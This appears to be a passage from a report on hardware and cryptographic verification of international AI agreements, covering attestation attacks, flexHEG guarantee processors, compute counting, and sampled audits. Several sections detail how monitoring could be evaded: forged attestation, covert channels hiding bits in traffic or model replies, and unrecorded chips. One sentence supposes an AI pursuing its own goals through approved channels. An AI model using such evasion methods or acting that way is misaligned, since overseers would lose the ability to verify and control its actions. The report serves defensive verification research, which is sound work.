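A fix helps a verifier only if the verifier rejects older firmware. Fixes also take time. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it the following April. They note that cloud companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, even though the cloud company may be the attacker.

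The weaknesses in memory encryption are harder to remove. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors, so a full fix probably requires new chips. AMD has occasionally fixed attacks outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes, released from December 2025, for one that requires physical access.

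AMD has also announced chips with a layer of sensors that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples will arrive in the second half of 2027, and that AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are specialised chips for uses such as defence and networking, not the server processors that the attacks above targeted. The sensors cover only the chip, so they might not detect an interposer in the memory socket. Protecting the memory would take something like a sealed enclosure around the whole board.

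### How much forgery cooperation can survive

Cooperation doesn't require perfect attestation. With the standard payoffs, forging a report is better than cooperating only if the forgery succeeds more than half the time. A penalty for detected forgery raises that limit. Suppose a forgery succeeds with probability f and gives the forger 5, while a forger who fails gets 1 from mutual defection but loses a deposit of 10. Mutual cooperation gives 3, so forging brings no advantage as long as 5f − 9(1 − f) ≤ 3, which allows f to be as high as 6/7.

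Larger penalties help less and less. If f is the share of forgeries that succeed, the penalty needed to deter forgery is (4f − 2)/(1 − f), which is 16 when f is 90% and 196 when f is 99%. If forgeries always succeed, no penalty for failure can deter them. The forgeries in Fabricked worked every time in the laboratory. So f is likely to be close to 1 for an owner who has a working attack and close to 0 for one who does not, and only the owner knows whether they have one.

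Penalties can also fall on honest players. Suppose the other side wrongly rejects honest evidence with probability e, perhaps because a security update changed the hash. With the same penalty of 10, an honest player gets 3(1 − e) − 9e = 3 − 12e on average. If e exceeds 1/6, this is less than the 1 the player could get by defecting openly without submitting a report.

The verifier, by contrast, must decide whether to cooperate when some counterparts may be forgers. Suppose a share q of them can forge successfully and always do, while the rest are honest and cooperate with anyone whose report passes. A player who follows the same honest rule gets 3 from honest counterparts and 0 from forgers, or 3(1 − q) on average. A player who always defects without forging gets 1 from everyone, so cooperating is better when q is below 2/3.

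That limit is high, but the share of forgers may rise above it. At q = 0.3, honest players earn 2.1 on average and forgers earn 3.8, so others have a reason to start forging. Cheap equipment makes this more likely. If one unit of payoff is worth $1,000, a successful forger gains $2,000 more from a single deal than an honest player, over 12 times the price of DDRop's parts.

These limits assume that each pair meets once, that players care only about their average payoff, and that the standard payoffs describe what is at stake. The last assumption is the least plausible for states. If one government disarms while its rival secretly does not, the result may be far worse than a payoff of 0. If S is −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating is better only if 3(1 − q) − 100q > 1, so q has to be below about 2%. A larger temptation lowers the other limit too. If T is 50, forging is the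 better choice once it succeeds more than about 4% of the time. States also have no court that could collect a penalty.

With only one rival, q is the probability that it has a working attack and would use it. Academic teams with modest equipment have repeatedly found such attacks, so a government could hardly put the chance that another great power has one below 2%. With today's chips and stakes like these, attestation alone would not justify cooperation.

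Dividing an agreement into stages can make it more tolerant of forgery. Suppose the two governments split it into 25 equal stages and can each see, after every stage, whether the other complied. If the rival cheats in the first stage, the honest side loses 100/25 = 4. Both then defect for the other 24 stages, which gives the honest side 24/25, for a total of about −3. Cooperating is then worthwhile as long as q is below about one third. Staging works for commitments such as dismantling equipment in batches, where cheating becomes visible before the next stage begins, but not for a secret program that is discovered only after it has done its damage.

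## What hardware has been proposed for agreements between states?

Chip makers designed today's attestation for customers who trust the people guarding the building, but a state checking its rival has to assume that the guards may be helping the rival cheat. The most detailed hardware proposal for that situation is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. It would seal each AI chip in a protective enclosure with a second, simpler processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. ARIA commissioned three reports on the idea, which appeared in April 2025.

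In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) credit the original concept to their co-author David Dalrymple. In Dalrymple's version, chips would enforce international rules entirely on their own. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was, and built-in limits would stop anyone from adding abusive rules later.

The group concluded that early devices could not work this way. A chip cannot detect whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. Nobody could justify trusting a new device to be free of faults either, so inspectors would have to visit and would need a register of who owned which chips. The reports therefore describe a less ambitious version, in which owners send at least a little information to others.

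### The guarantee processor

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would ideally sit on the only path for data and instructions into and out of the AI chip. A chip in a forbidden training run may do the same kind of arithmetic as a chip in a permitted one, so the guarantee processor also has to monitor how data moves between chips. It could encrypt outgoing data so only approved devices could read it.

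Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that this should be a separate processor because it can be simple enough for outsiders to audit, and its designers can publish everything about it without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat a small sample of the AI chip's work.

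They favour placing it in the network card, which connects a machine's GPUs to the rest of the data centre. Other companies can make these cards, and Amazon already uses its own in Nvidia systems. They also roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic on this connection would take only about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, compared with 11% for all traffic between the chip and its memory. However, a network card has to read the chip's memory through other components, which a skilled attacker might use to feed it false data.

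### The enclosure

The enclosure would contain the AI chip's memory as well as both processors, which would make it much harder to insert an interposer like DDRop's. Petrie and Aarne describe two levels of protection. A tamper-evident enclosure lets inspectors see that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one detects an attempt to open it and reacts, for example by erasing its keys or destroying the chip.

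The enclosure could detect tampering by continuously measuring the electrical properties of a fine wire mesh in its walls, using a battery when the power is off. It could then destroy the chip by releasing a surge of stored electricity, permanently closing tiny switches that must stay open for the chip to work, or igniting a reactive material on the chip's surface. The surge is the easiest to add to existing chips.

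Heat and repairs make AI chips harder to seal than the small security devices that are already sealed. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air, liquid or heat has to pass through the enclosure. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware caused most of the unexpected stops. A large enclosure around many chips is easier to design than one around each chip, but it is more likely to contain a part that needs replacing. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open it.

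Nobody has publicly broken the few security devices that hold the highest rating under the main US standard. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. That cost matters a great deal for a forbidden training run, which might need thousands of altered chips, but very little for stealing a model, which may need only one.

### From software to a new chip

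| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in existing TEEs | Quickest to introduce | The owner can run other software instead, or attack the hardware |
| New firmware for processors already in the machine | No new parts | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders may be unable to audit the processor |
| A retrofitted guarantee processor and enclosure | Works with chips already in use | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
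| A guarantee processor built into the AI chip or its circuit board | Hardest to bypass | Takes years and cannot protect existing chips |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the built-in version to all leading designs would take one to four years. The previous generation would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They think new firmware or a retrofit could be in use within two to four years if it proves easy to integrate.

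### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne's main worked example is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ordinary records are weak evidence of compliance with such a limit. A company could claim to use 80% of a data centre to run finished models and 20% for training, while using all of it for one large training run. It could also describe parts of one run as several unrelated projects.

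Suppose an agreement limits any training run to 10²⁶ operations. A flexHEG system could check it as follows:

1. The developer's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending the result to another chip. The linked record of these operations is called a compute graph.
2. The guarantee processor recalculates random parts of the results to confirm that the chip did what the software declared. Encrypted connections let it confirm transfers between chips.
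3. Each chip starts with its memory cleared, a new identification number and a count of zero. Its guarantee processor adds to the count as the chip works.
4. Whenever a chip sends data to another, it attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to that data, with each one's count. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already in the log, it keeps the higher count.
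5. The guarantee processor adds up the counts. Below the limit, it can sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the exact total. At the limit, it either withholds the certificate or stops the chip, depending on the agreement.

The logs list each chip's operations separately to avoid counting the same work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the logs list 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B.

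| Event | With a single running total | With a separate count for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | A has 2,000 | A has A: 2,000 |
| B finishes its work | B has 3,000 | B has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 5,000, which is wrong | A has A: 2,000 and B: 1,000, a total of 3,000 |

A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, but a full compute graph for 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte per second. The processors would therefore have to check the graph in pieces and keep only the counts.

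A developer might still disguise the results of an earlier run as new training data, hiding the operations used to produce them. To counter this, an auditor could inspect the data beforehand and sign its hash, or the system could impose a delay before accepting outside data. With a three-month delay, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take at least 27 months.

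The logs could also help address distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation among the ways around laws that limit training compute. If the larger model's outputs carried their log, that model's operations would count towards the smaller model's total.

Even an accurate count of the computing used is an imperfect measure of danger, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Ansari also notes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. More meaningful rules, such as requiring a model to pass a safety test, are harder to check automatically because a developer could train the model to pass it.

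### Verifying a rule and enforcing it

A flexHEG device set up only to verify would report whether its owner had followed a rule. The owner could still break the rule or stop reporting at any time, and other states would have to respond, for example with sanctions or by leaving the agreement. A device set up to enforce the rule would block the forbidden computation.

Verification makes an agreement more like a repeated game, while enforcement makes it more like a program game, because a state commits to a program that it cannot replace on its own.

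Verifying an agreement and enforcing one require different enclosures. A state that cheats on a verified agreement wants to keep its cheating secret, so an enclosure that shows visible damage may be enough to deter it. Leaving evidence would not deter a state that openly abandons an enforced agreement, so to stop it the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the guarantee processor.

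Enforcement on the chip has an advantage against smugglers and terrorist groups, who may ignore sanctions, because a stolen chip would still block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also consider using such enforcement in military systems, for example to make drones wait for human approval, as the Shenzhen agreement would require, but they regard this as speculative. The two sides would need a way to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war began, and a way for a rival to confirm that the swap was blocked without learning too much about the weapon.

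### Two kinds of agreement

In a verification-based agreement, states would add flexHEG to a large share of their data-centre chips and use it to prove that they were keeping to agreed limits. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce the limits, which no state could change alone. A state that could make its own chips might still leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones, but this would take time and give other states a chance to react.

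Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare how stable these agreements would be. Two powers can keep the agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or one can secretly break it and start a race. Winning the race is worth w and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both with probability c, and otherwise the power that broke the agreement first wins with probability v. Breaking the agreement is worth w(1 − c)v on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

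If w is 1.5 and c is 10%, neither side gains by defecting unless its chance of winning is above about 74%. If w is 2, that threshold falls to about 56%, so the result depends heavily on how much a government values dominance. The agreement is stable even if the first defector is certain to win when c exceeds 1 − 1/w, which is one third for w = 1.5. (The report gives this limit as 1/w, which does not follow from its own formula.)

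In the model, verification works better than an enforced ruleset if violations are detected quickly. The other side can respond immediately, so the first to defect gains only a small lead and v stays near one half. Under an enforced ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips remained locked. But verification leaves both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the agreement could lead to a sudden and dangerous race.

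Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose the race than suffer a catastrophe has more reason to take the risk, especially when c is low.

### Changing the rules

Rules need to change as AI develops, but a state would not accept a system that let its rivals rewrite them at will. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Small adjustments could need fewer signatures than a complete replacement.

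The value of k determines who has a veto. If a change requires seven of ten votes, a state or bloc needs four to block it. If a state has fewer, the others could approve a rule that slows down its type of chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every member of a small group of states or blocs to sign new rules.

Updates also have to reach every chip. If installing them were optional, a state could keep the old rules while its rivals moved to stricter ones. In the basic design, each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip without a newer version stops working. But then any state with a veto could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new versions.

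To prevent this, a majority could extend the existing version. If a single signature were enough, a state could approve stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own use. Requiring a majority makes this harder, and chips could also attest to the version they are running. Aarne and Petrie also suggest, without working out the details, keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers every approval and will not sign two conflicting ones.

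Because the power to set the rules is open to abuse, two other safeguards would limit how restrictive they could become. A chip whose rules had expired could fall back on a permanent baseline that always allowed small computations, or the rules could start out strict and only ever become looser. Both would reassure owners but make mistakes harder to correct. Nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent baseline without the owner's cooperation, and if rules could only loosen, nobody could tighten them to address a newly discovered danger.

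### Simpler mechanisms

Some proposals need much less new hardware. In one, a trusted server verifies a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it cannot seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million in total over several years.

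Location verification would help a country check that exported chips had not moved elsewhere. It is less useful between two powers that keep their chips on their own territory, because it does not show what the chips are computing. It also depends on keeping the chip's key secret, since anyone who extracts the key can answer the server's location check from a different machine near the server.

Offline licensing limits the use of a chip by requiring a new signed licence after a set time or a set amount of work. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the licence can arrive by any route. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. Another would spread about 10,000 small licence checkers across a chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The checkers would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari doubts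 that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

A licence can stop a smuggled chip from working, but it cannot show whether a computation is permitted. The issuer can also switch off another country's chips, a political problem that Ansari considers harder than the technical one.

Existing TEEs can record which software and data a developer used in a training run and sign the record. Petrie and Aarne think this may be good enough for regulating companies within a country, where a large effort to break the hardware is hard to hide. Between states, it could serve as a stopgap, supported by inspections and intelligence.

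Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and one rated "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Usable now |
| Location verification through software | Near-term |
| Location verification with strong protection against tampering | Needs research |
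| Attestation of AI workloads in TEEs, to the standard an agreement needs | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| FlexHEG reports | Needs research |
| Hardware licences that disable a chip | Needs research |
| Several states jointly approving each training run with cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Ansari gives TEEs a low rating partly because Nvidia's confidential mode covered only one GPU at a time. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs show that this limit no longer applies within a single machine, though training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs.

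Apart from inspections, the mechanisms that would be most useful for a treaty are the least ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that better access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in.

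### Lead times and chips already sold

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. Meeting the 2027 target now looks very unlikely. The prototype they mention only measures a chip's power use, and a year after their report Ansari still listed flexHEG among the mechanisms that need research.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this hardware in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. The estimates differ partly because a retrofit does not require companies to replace their chips.

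Petrie and Aarne outline a retrofit project costing $10 million to $100 million. Designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and developing the language for compute graphs and the system that checks them would take about 20 person-years. If such a project began at the end of 2026 and took the two to four years they estimate, the first large installations would be in place between late 2028 and late 2030.

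Delay also increases the number of unprotected chips. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If every new chip had flexHEG from today and growth continued at that rate, existing chips would provide only about 8% of the total after three years, but they could still train any model they can train now. An agreement that slowed chip production would also keep the older chips important for longer.

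Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based partly on manufacturers' sales records, followed by inspections and retrofits where possible. They accept that this would miss some chips, but argue that countries with more computing power would also have better models and could use them for defence, so an agreement could concentrate on the most advanced systems. This is less reassuring if today's chips are already enough to train a model capable of catastrophic harm.

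Waiting could also make it harder to require changes to all of the most advanced chips. Such a requirement is practical now because only a few companies can make these chips. Ansari warns that the opportunity may not last, partly because China is investing heavily in its own production.

### Backdoors in the design or the factory

A government that helped design flexHEG could hide a weakness in it. Publishing the design makes this harder but does not rule it out, and flaws in an enclosure are particularly hard to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other.

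States that could not work together might each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. The device would stop if the two processors gave different results, so neither state could break the rules through a backdoor in its own processor. Each could also build an enclosure, with one inside the other. Duplicating the hardware roughly doubles the cost of protection and lets one faulty or malicious processor shut down the chip.

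A factory could also alter chips after everyone had approved the design. Aarne and Petrie propose having observers in the factories, testing each processor somewhere other than where it was made, and assigning finished devices to buyers at random. Inspectors would also take apart about one device in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, assuming they recognised the change. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be only about 10%. Like random proofs of a model's replies, such sampling works best against large-scale cheating.

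### Resistance from makers and buyers

Chip makers would have to share design details or accept another company's parts in their machines. The largest data-centre operators have their own network hardware, and replacing it would be expensive. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers might tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost under normal conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Buyers would also object if a false alarm could destroy a chip.

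Petrie and colleagues reply that companies already want some of the same technology to protect their models from theft. Early versions could combine existing TEEs with a new network card, seals and cameras. Governments could increase demand by requiring such protection for exported chips or for their own data centres. Commercial demand is less likely to produce a device that a rival state can trust, because a company protecting its own model does not need to prove anything to a foreign government.

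Countries that import chips may fear that a foreign power could disable those chips. A device that only verifies avoids this problem if it cannot block the owner's work. A device that enforces rules could let a chip keep running with a signature from any one of several major states, so that no single state could switch it off.

### Chips outside the scheme

The simplest way to evade flexHEG is to use other chips. Enforcement in a few data centres would do little to stop a state willing to break the rules openly, because it could move the work elsewhere. Even under a wider agreement, a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing and send them to a secret site.

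Aarne and Petrie would respond with a register of chips and factories, random inspections and continued spying. Licences could disable chips that their owners report missing. FlexHEG devices could also encrypt the most advanced models so that the models run only on other approved devices. An unregistered chip might still work, but its owner would have to steal a model or train one.

Gaming chips are harder to control because there are so many of them. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could leave them out, since anyone buying enough for a large cluster would attract attention, and they doubt that anyone could ever train a leading model on home computers. Ansari is more worried about training spread across many small sites. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. These models are much smaller than the leading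 ones, but the methods are improving, and a register that covered only large data centres would miss such training.

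## Can rival states verify computing without trusting the same chip?

FlexHEG's guarantee processor would have to satisfy two governments that each suspect the other of tampering with it. Some researchers doubt that any chip could satisfy both, and have designed systems in which each side relies only on its own electronics.

### Why one trusted chip may be out of reach

A factory can change a chip in ways that inspectors are unlikely to find. Chip makers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have built a hidden weakness into a chip by altering only its dopants. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), the altered chip has the same layout as the original, and even an electron microscope would hardly reveal the difference. *Verification for International AI Governance*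 (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip. The techniques that might work would destroy the chip, so a state could not use them on a chip it plans to rely on.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* (2017), which describes work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains that an inspector has to measure an object to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal secrets of its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as "pass" or "fail". The host country must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector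 must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show "pass".

One such system, CIVET, uses simple hardware that both sides can inspect and software they develop together. But Cankaya writes that three decades of research have produced no jointly trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), by specialists who test security equipment for weaknesses, warns that information barriers and tamper-indicating seals are particularly likely to become security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them.

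Kemp and colleagues designed a nuclear warhead check that protects sensitive measurements with a physical hash instead of electronics or software, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. Checks that compare one warhead with another still need a reference warhead that everyone accepts as real. Computing has an advantage here because each side can repeat a computation on its own machines and see whether it gets the same answer.

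### Record everything, then check a sample

Cankaya's working draft, from August 2026, uses this advantage. It describes a system that states could add to existing AI chips to check, for example, that a data centre runs only approved models and never uses them for forbidden purposes. Suppose that state A operates the data centre and state B checks it:

1. A divides its AI chips into groups, perhaps of a few hundred. Inspectors confirm that each group's only connection to the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies traffic.
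2. The tap hashes everything that crosses the connection, including requests, replies and files. B receives only the hashes, which commit A to its records without revealing them.
3. A receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. A keeps the original data and a list of the job that each hash belongs to.
4. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choices to an audit room inside A's data centre.
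5. A supplies the data behind those hashes. If any data is missing or does not match its hash, A has failed the check.
6. A, B and a third party each have their own computer in the room. Each computer re-runs the chosen jobs, compares the results with the records and tests whether the jobs followed the rules.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room and both states see it. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

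B relies on its own computer to detect cheating, and A relies on its own to block any output beyond the agreed verdict. B's computer could still leak a little of A's secret information by disagreeing on purpose, since each deliberate fault can reveal one bit to B. The two states would therefore agree in advance on how many unexplained faults to tolerate.

Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which B cannot fully check either. B therefore runs the work on an untrusted AI chip controlled by a small, simple processor. The processor sends the chip the inputs but withholds A's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip cannot simply copy it. The processor then compares the two results itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that a backdoor could still compromise tests on the same kind of chip that A uses, and suggests that B also have A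 convert its code to run on B's own hardware.

### Glass instead of trusted electronics

Both states do have to trust the parts that control where data goes, so Cankaya makes these parts simple enough to inspect. A passive splitter sends the same light to both states. In its simplest form it is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. For a closer look, the states can swap out any of these parts and take it to a laboratory at short notice.

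The link that carries B's choices into the audit room must be one-way, or B might use it to extract secrets. B's end therefore has a laser but no light detector, and the room's end has a detector but no laser. A can also monitor the fibre for light travelling out of the room.

B's tap could hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light pulses that carry hashes to B. To remove any such message, A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light on its own schedule. A could alter the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the output to the tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

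The design replaces trust in a chip with trust in guards, walls and cables. If A could hide a radio in the building or send signals through the power lines, data could leave without passing the tap. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But an order to attack could fit in a single bit, so the system would be much better at containing a secretly trained model than at stopping the kind of order the Shenzhen agreement concerns.

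### A gateway for a whole data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a more detailed design for the recording equipment, called a Secure Gateway Device. The device hashes traffic and also removes places where A could hide data. For example, a computer opening an internet connection can choose its own port number from a wide range, so it can send one hidden bit by choosing 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.

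The gateway replaces such numbers with random ones. If either state chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the states generate them together. Each picks a number and publishes a commitment to it. Once both commitments are public, the states reveal their numbers. If A picked 1011 and B picked 0110, the result is 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ. Neither state can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

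The gateway also releases traffic on a fixed schedule so that A cannot signal through timing. Some hidden channels would remain. The table gives Cankaya and colleagues' estimates. The last two are for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity.

| Where A could hide data | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window, on one link | About 1,900 bits per second |
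| Small variations in the AI models' replies | About 40 million bits per second |
| Replies cut short by faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more information than the number of packets, so the gateway would have to fix both. The replies are the most serious problem. Even if B re-runs them, A may be able to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, and the cluster produces 400 million tokens per second. In this worst case, A could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days.

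The hashes could also reveal secrets. If each one covered a single token in a predictable format, B could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Storing the records appears affordable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would produce at most about 1,260 petabytes of records in a year, and disks to hold them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

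Nobody has built the gateway. Its only measured result comes from a Python simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that removes hidden signals from traffic at the higher speed, so the target is plausible, but they designed that hardware for an owner who trusts it. The complete system still needs a working prototype and testing by experts who try to break it.

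### How much a random sample catches

If B checks a random 0.1% of A's jobs, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 forbidden jobs. If A needs to run 5,000 forbidden jobs, the chance rises to 99%. The same arithmetic applies to taking apart one flexHEG device in 1,000.

With the standard payoffs, A gains by cheating if it escapes detection more than half the time, so it can risk up to 692 forbidden jobs. If T is 50, it can risk almost 3,200.

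Checking a fixed share of the work can also require a lot of hardware. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. To check 0.1% of the requests, B would have to re-run 17 million a day, which would take about 200 GPUs running at the original speed.

Making a fixed number of checks takes far less computing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. For this fleet, though, 0.1% means 17 million false records a day. If A ran only 1,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.02% chance of catching one.

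These calculations assume that A wants to keep its cheating secret and would be harmed by exposure. The draft takes this assumption from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied opponents that cheat only if they expect to avoid detection. One reader objected that an AI system pursuing its own goals might not be deterred by later punishment. If such a system acted through approved channels, its traffic would also match the hashes.

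Exposure may also come too late to undo an advantage A has already gained, even if B can search old records again with better software. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check each new model before A can use it. A's data centre would encrypt the model with keys from both states, and B would release its key only after the model had passed. A would lose its investment if it could not show that it had followed the rules. However, B could delay A's legitimate models by withholding its key.

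### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a job is useful only if an honest repeat gives the same result. AI chips round their numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each step rounds back to 100, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order a chip uses depends on details such as how many requests it handles at once. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

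If B has to tolerate small differences, A can hide data in them, which is the source of the 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya proposes that A record everything that affects the rounding, including the chip type, the software versions, how the chips divide the work and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes constantly while a model is serving users. With this record, B's computer can reproduce the exact arithmetic, as Cankaya has demonstrated in software for a model with four billion parameters.

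One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips in software takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. At that rate, re-running 0.1% of A's jobs would take ten times as much computing as all the original jobs together, but re-running 3,200 of the 17 billion daily requests would take only about 0.2% of the computing used for that day's requests. Cankaya's method may need less computing because it reproduces the order of additions rather than the whole chip. B could also re-run the work on an untrusted chip of the same type as A's.

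A critic of the draft argued that one unpredictable component in the software would prevent exact replay, and that companies would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. Cankaya replied that much of the software for running finished models already gives repeatable results, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model. The critic accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and relying on audits of newly trained ones until methods for checking training are ready.

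### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both states help to build, guard and inspect. A would send it encrypted records, and B would send it secret tests. The centre would confirm that the records matched the earlier hashes, run the tests, report the results and delete A's data.

In this plan, hashes of A's work could come from the confidential computing features of existing AI chips, separate devices on the network, or both. Using both would give B two independent roots of trust. The network devices have only one narrow job, so older factories could make them, perhaps with both states supervising. If the states could not agree on a device, each could supply its own, as with flexHEG's guarantee processors, and they could compare the hashes.

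Cankaya's audit room keeps A's secrets, even encrypted ones, inside A's data centre, but B's equipment has to handle secrets at every site with an audit room. A neutral centre would leave fewer places to guard, but A would have to send its most valuable data off-site. Either way, a leak of a few bits could matter. An audit room might need only three racks of servers, so it would be much easier to guard closely than a whole data centre.

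Harack and colleagues thought that separate verification devices might be designed, built and installed in several months of focused work, while new features inside AI chips would take several years. The estimate for separate devices looks optimistic, since almost a year later the gateway existed only as a design and a slow simulation. Harack and colleagues also judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

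For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even after those five years. One option they suggested for armed forces was a data centre in a shipping container. Both states would inspect and seal it, and the owner could then move it to a secret location. It would keep sending evidence through the owner's network, which would hide where it was.

All this depends on governments wanting such checks. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, whose proposed subjects include human oversight and independent checks. The announcement is evidence of political interest, but the compact is so far only a British proposal.

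### Computing that never enters the records

B can sample only the jobs that A's equipment recorded. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, 100 hidden chips, or 1% of the total, could reach the draft treaty's strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. B would find nothing wrong even if it re-ran every job from the other 9,900 chips.

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, divide the problem into four things that B has to establish.

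| What B has to establish | How A could cheat | How B could check |
|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | Give a false account of a job | Re-run a random sample |
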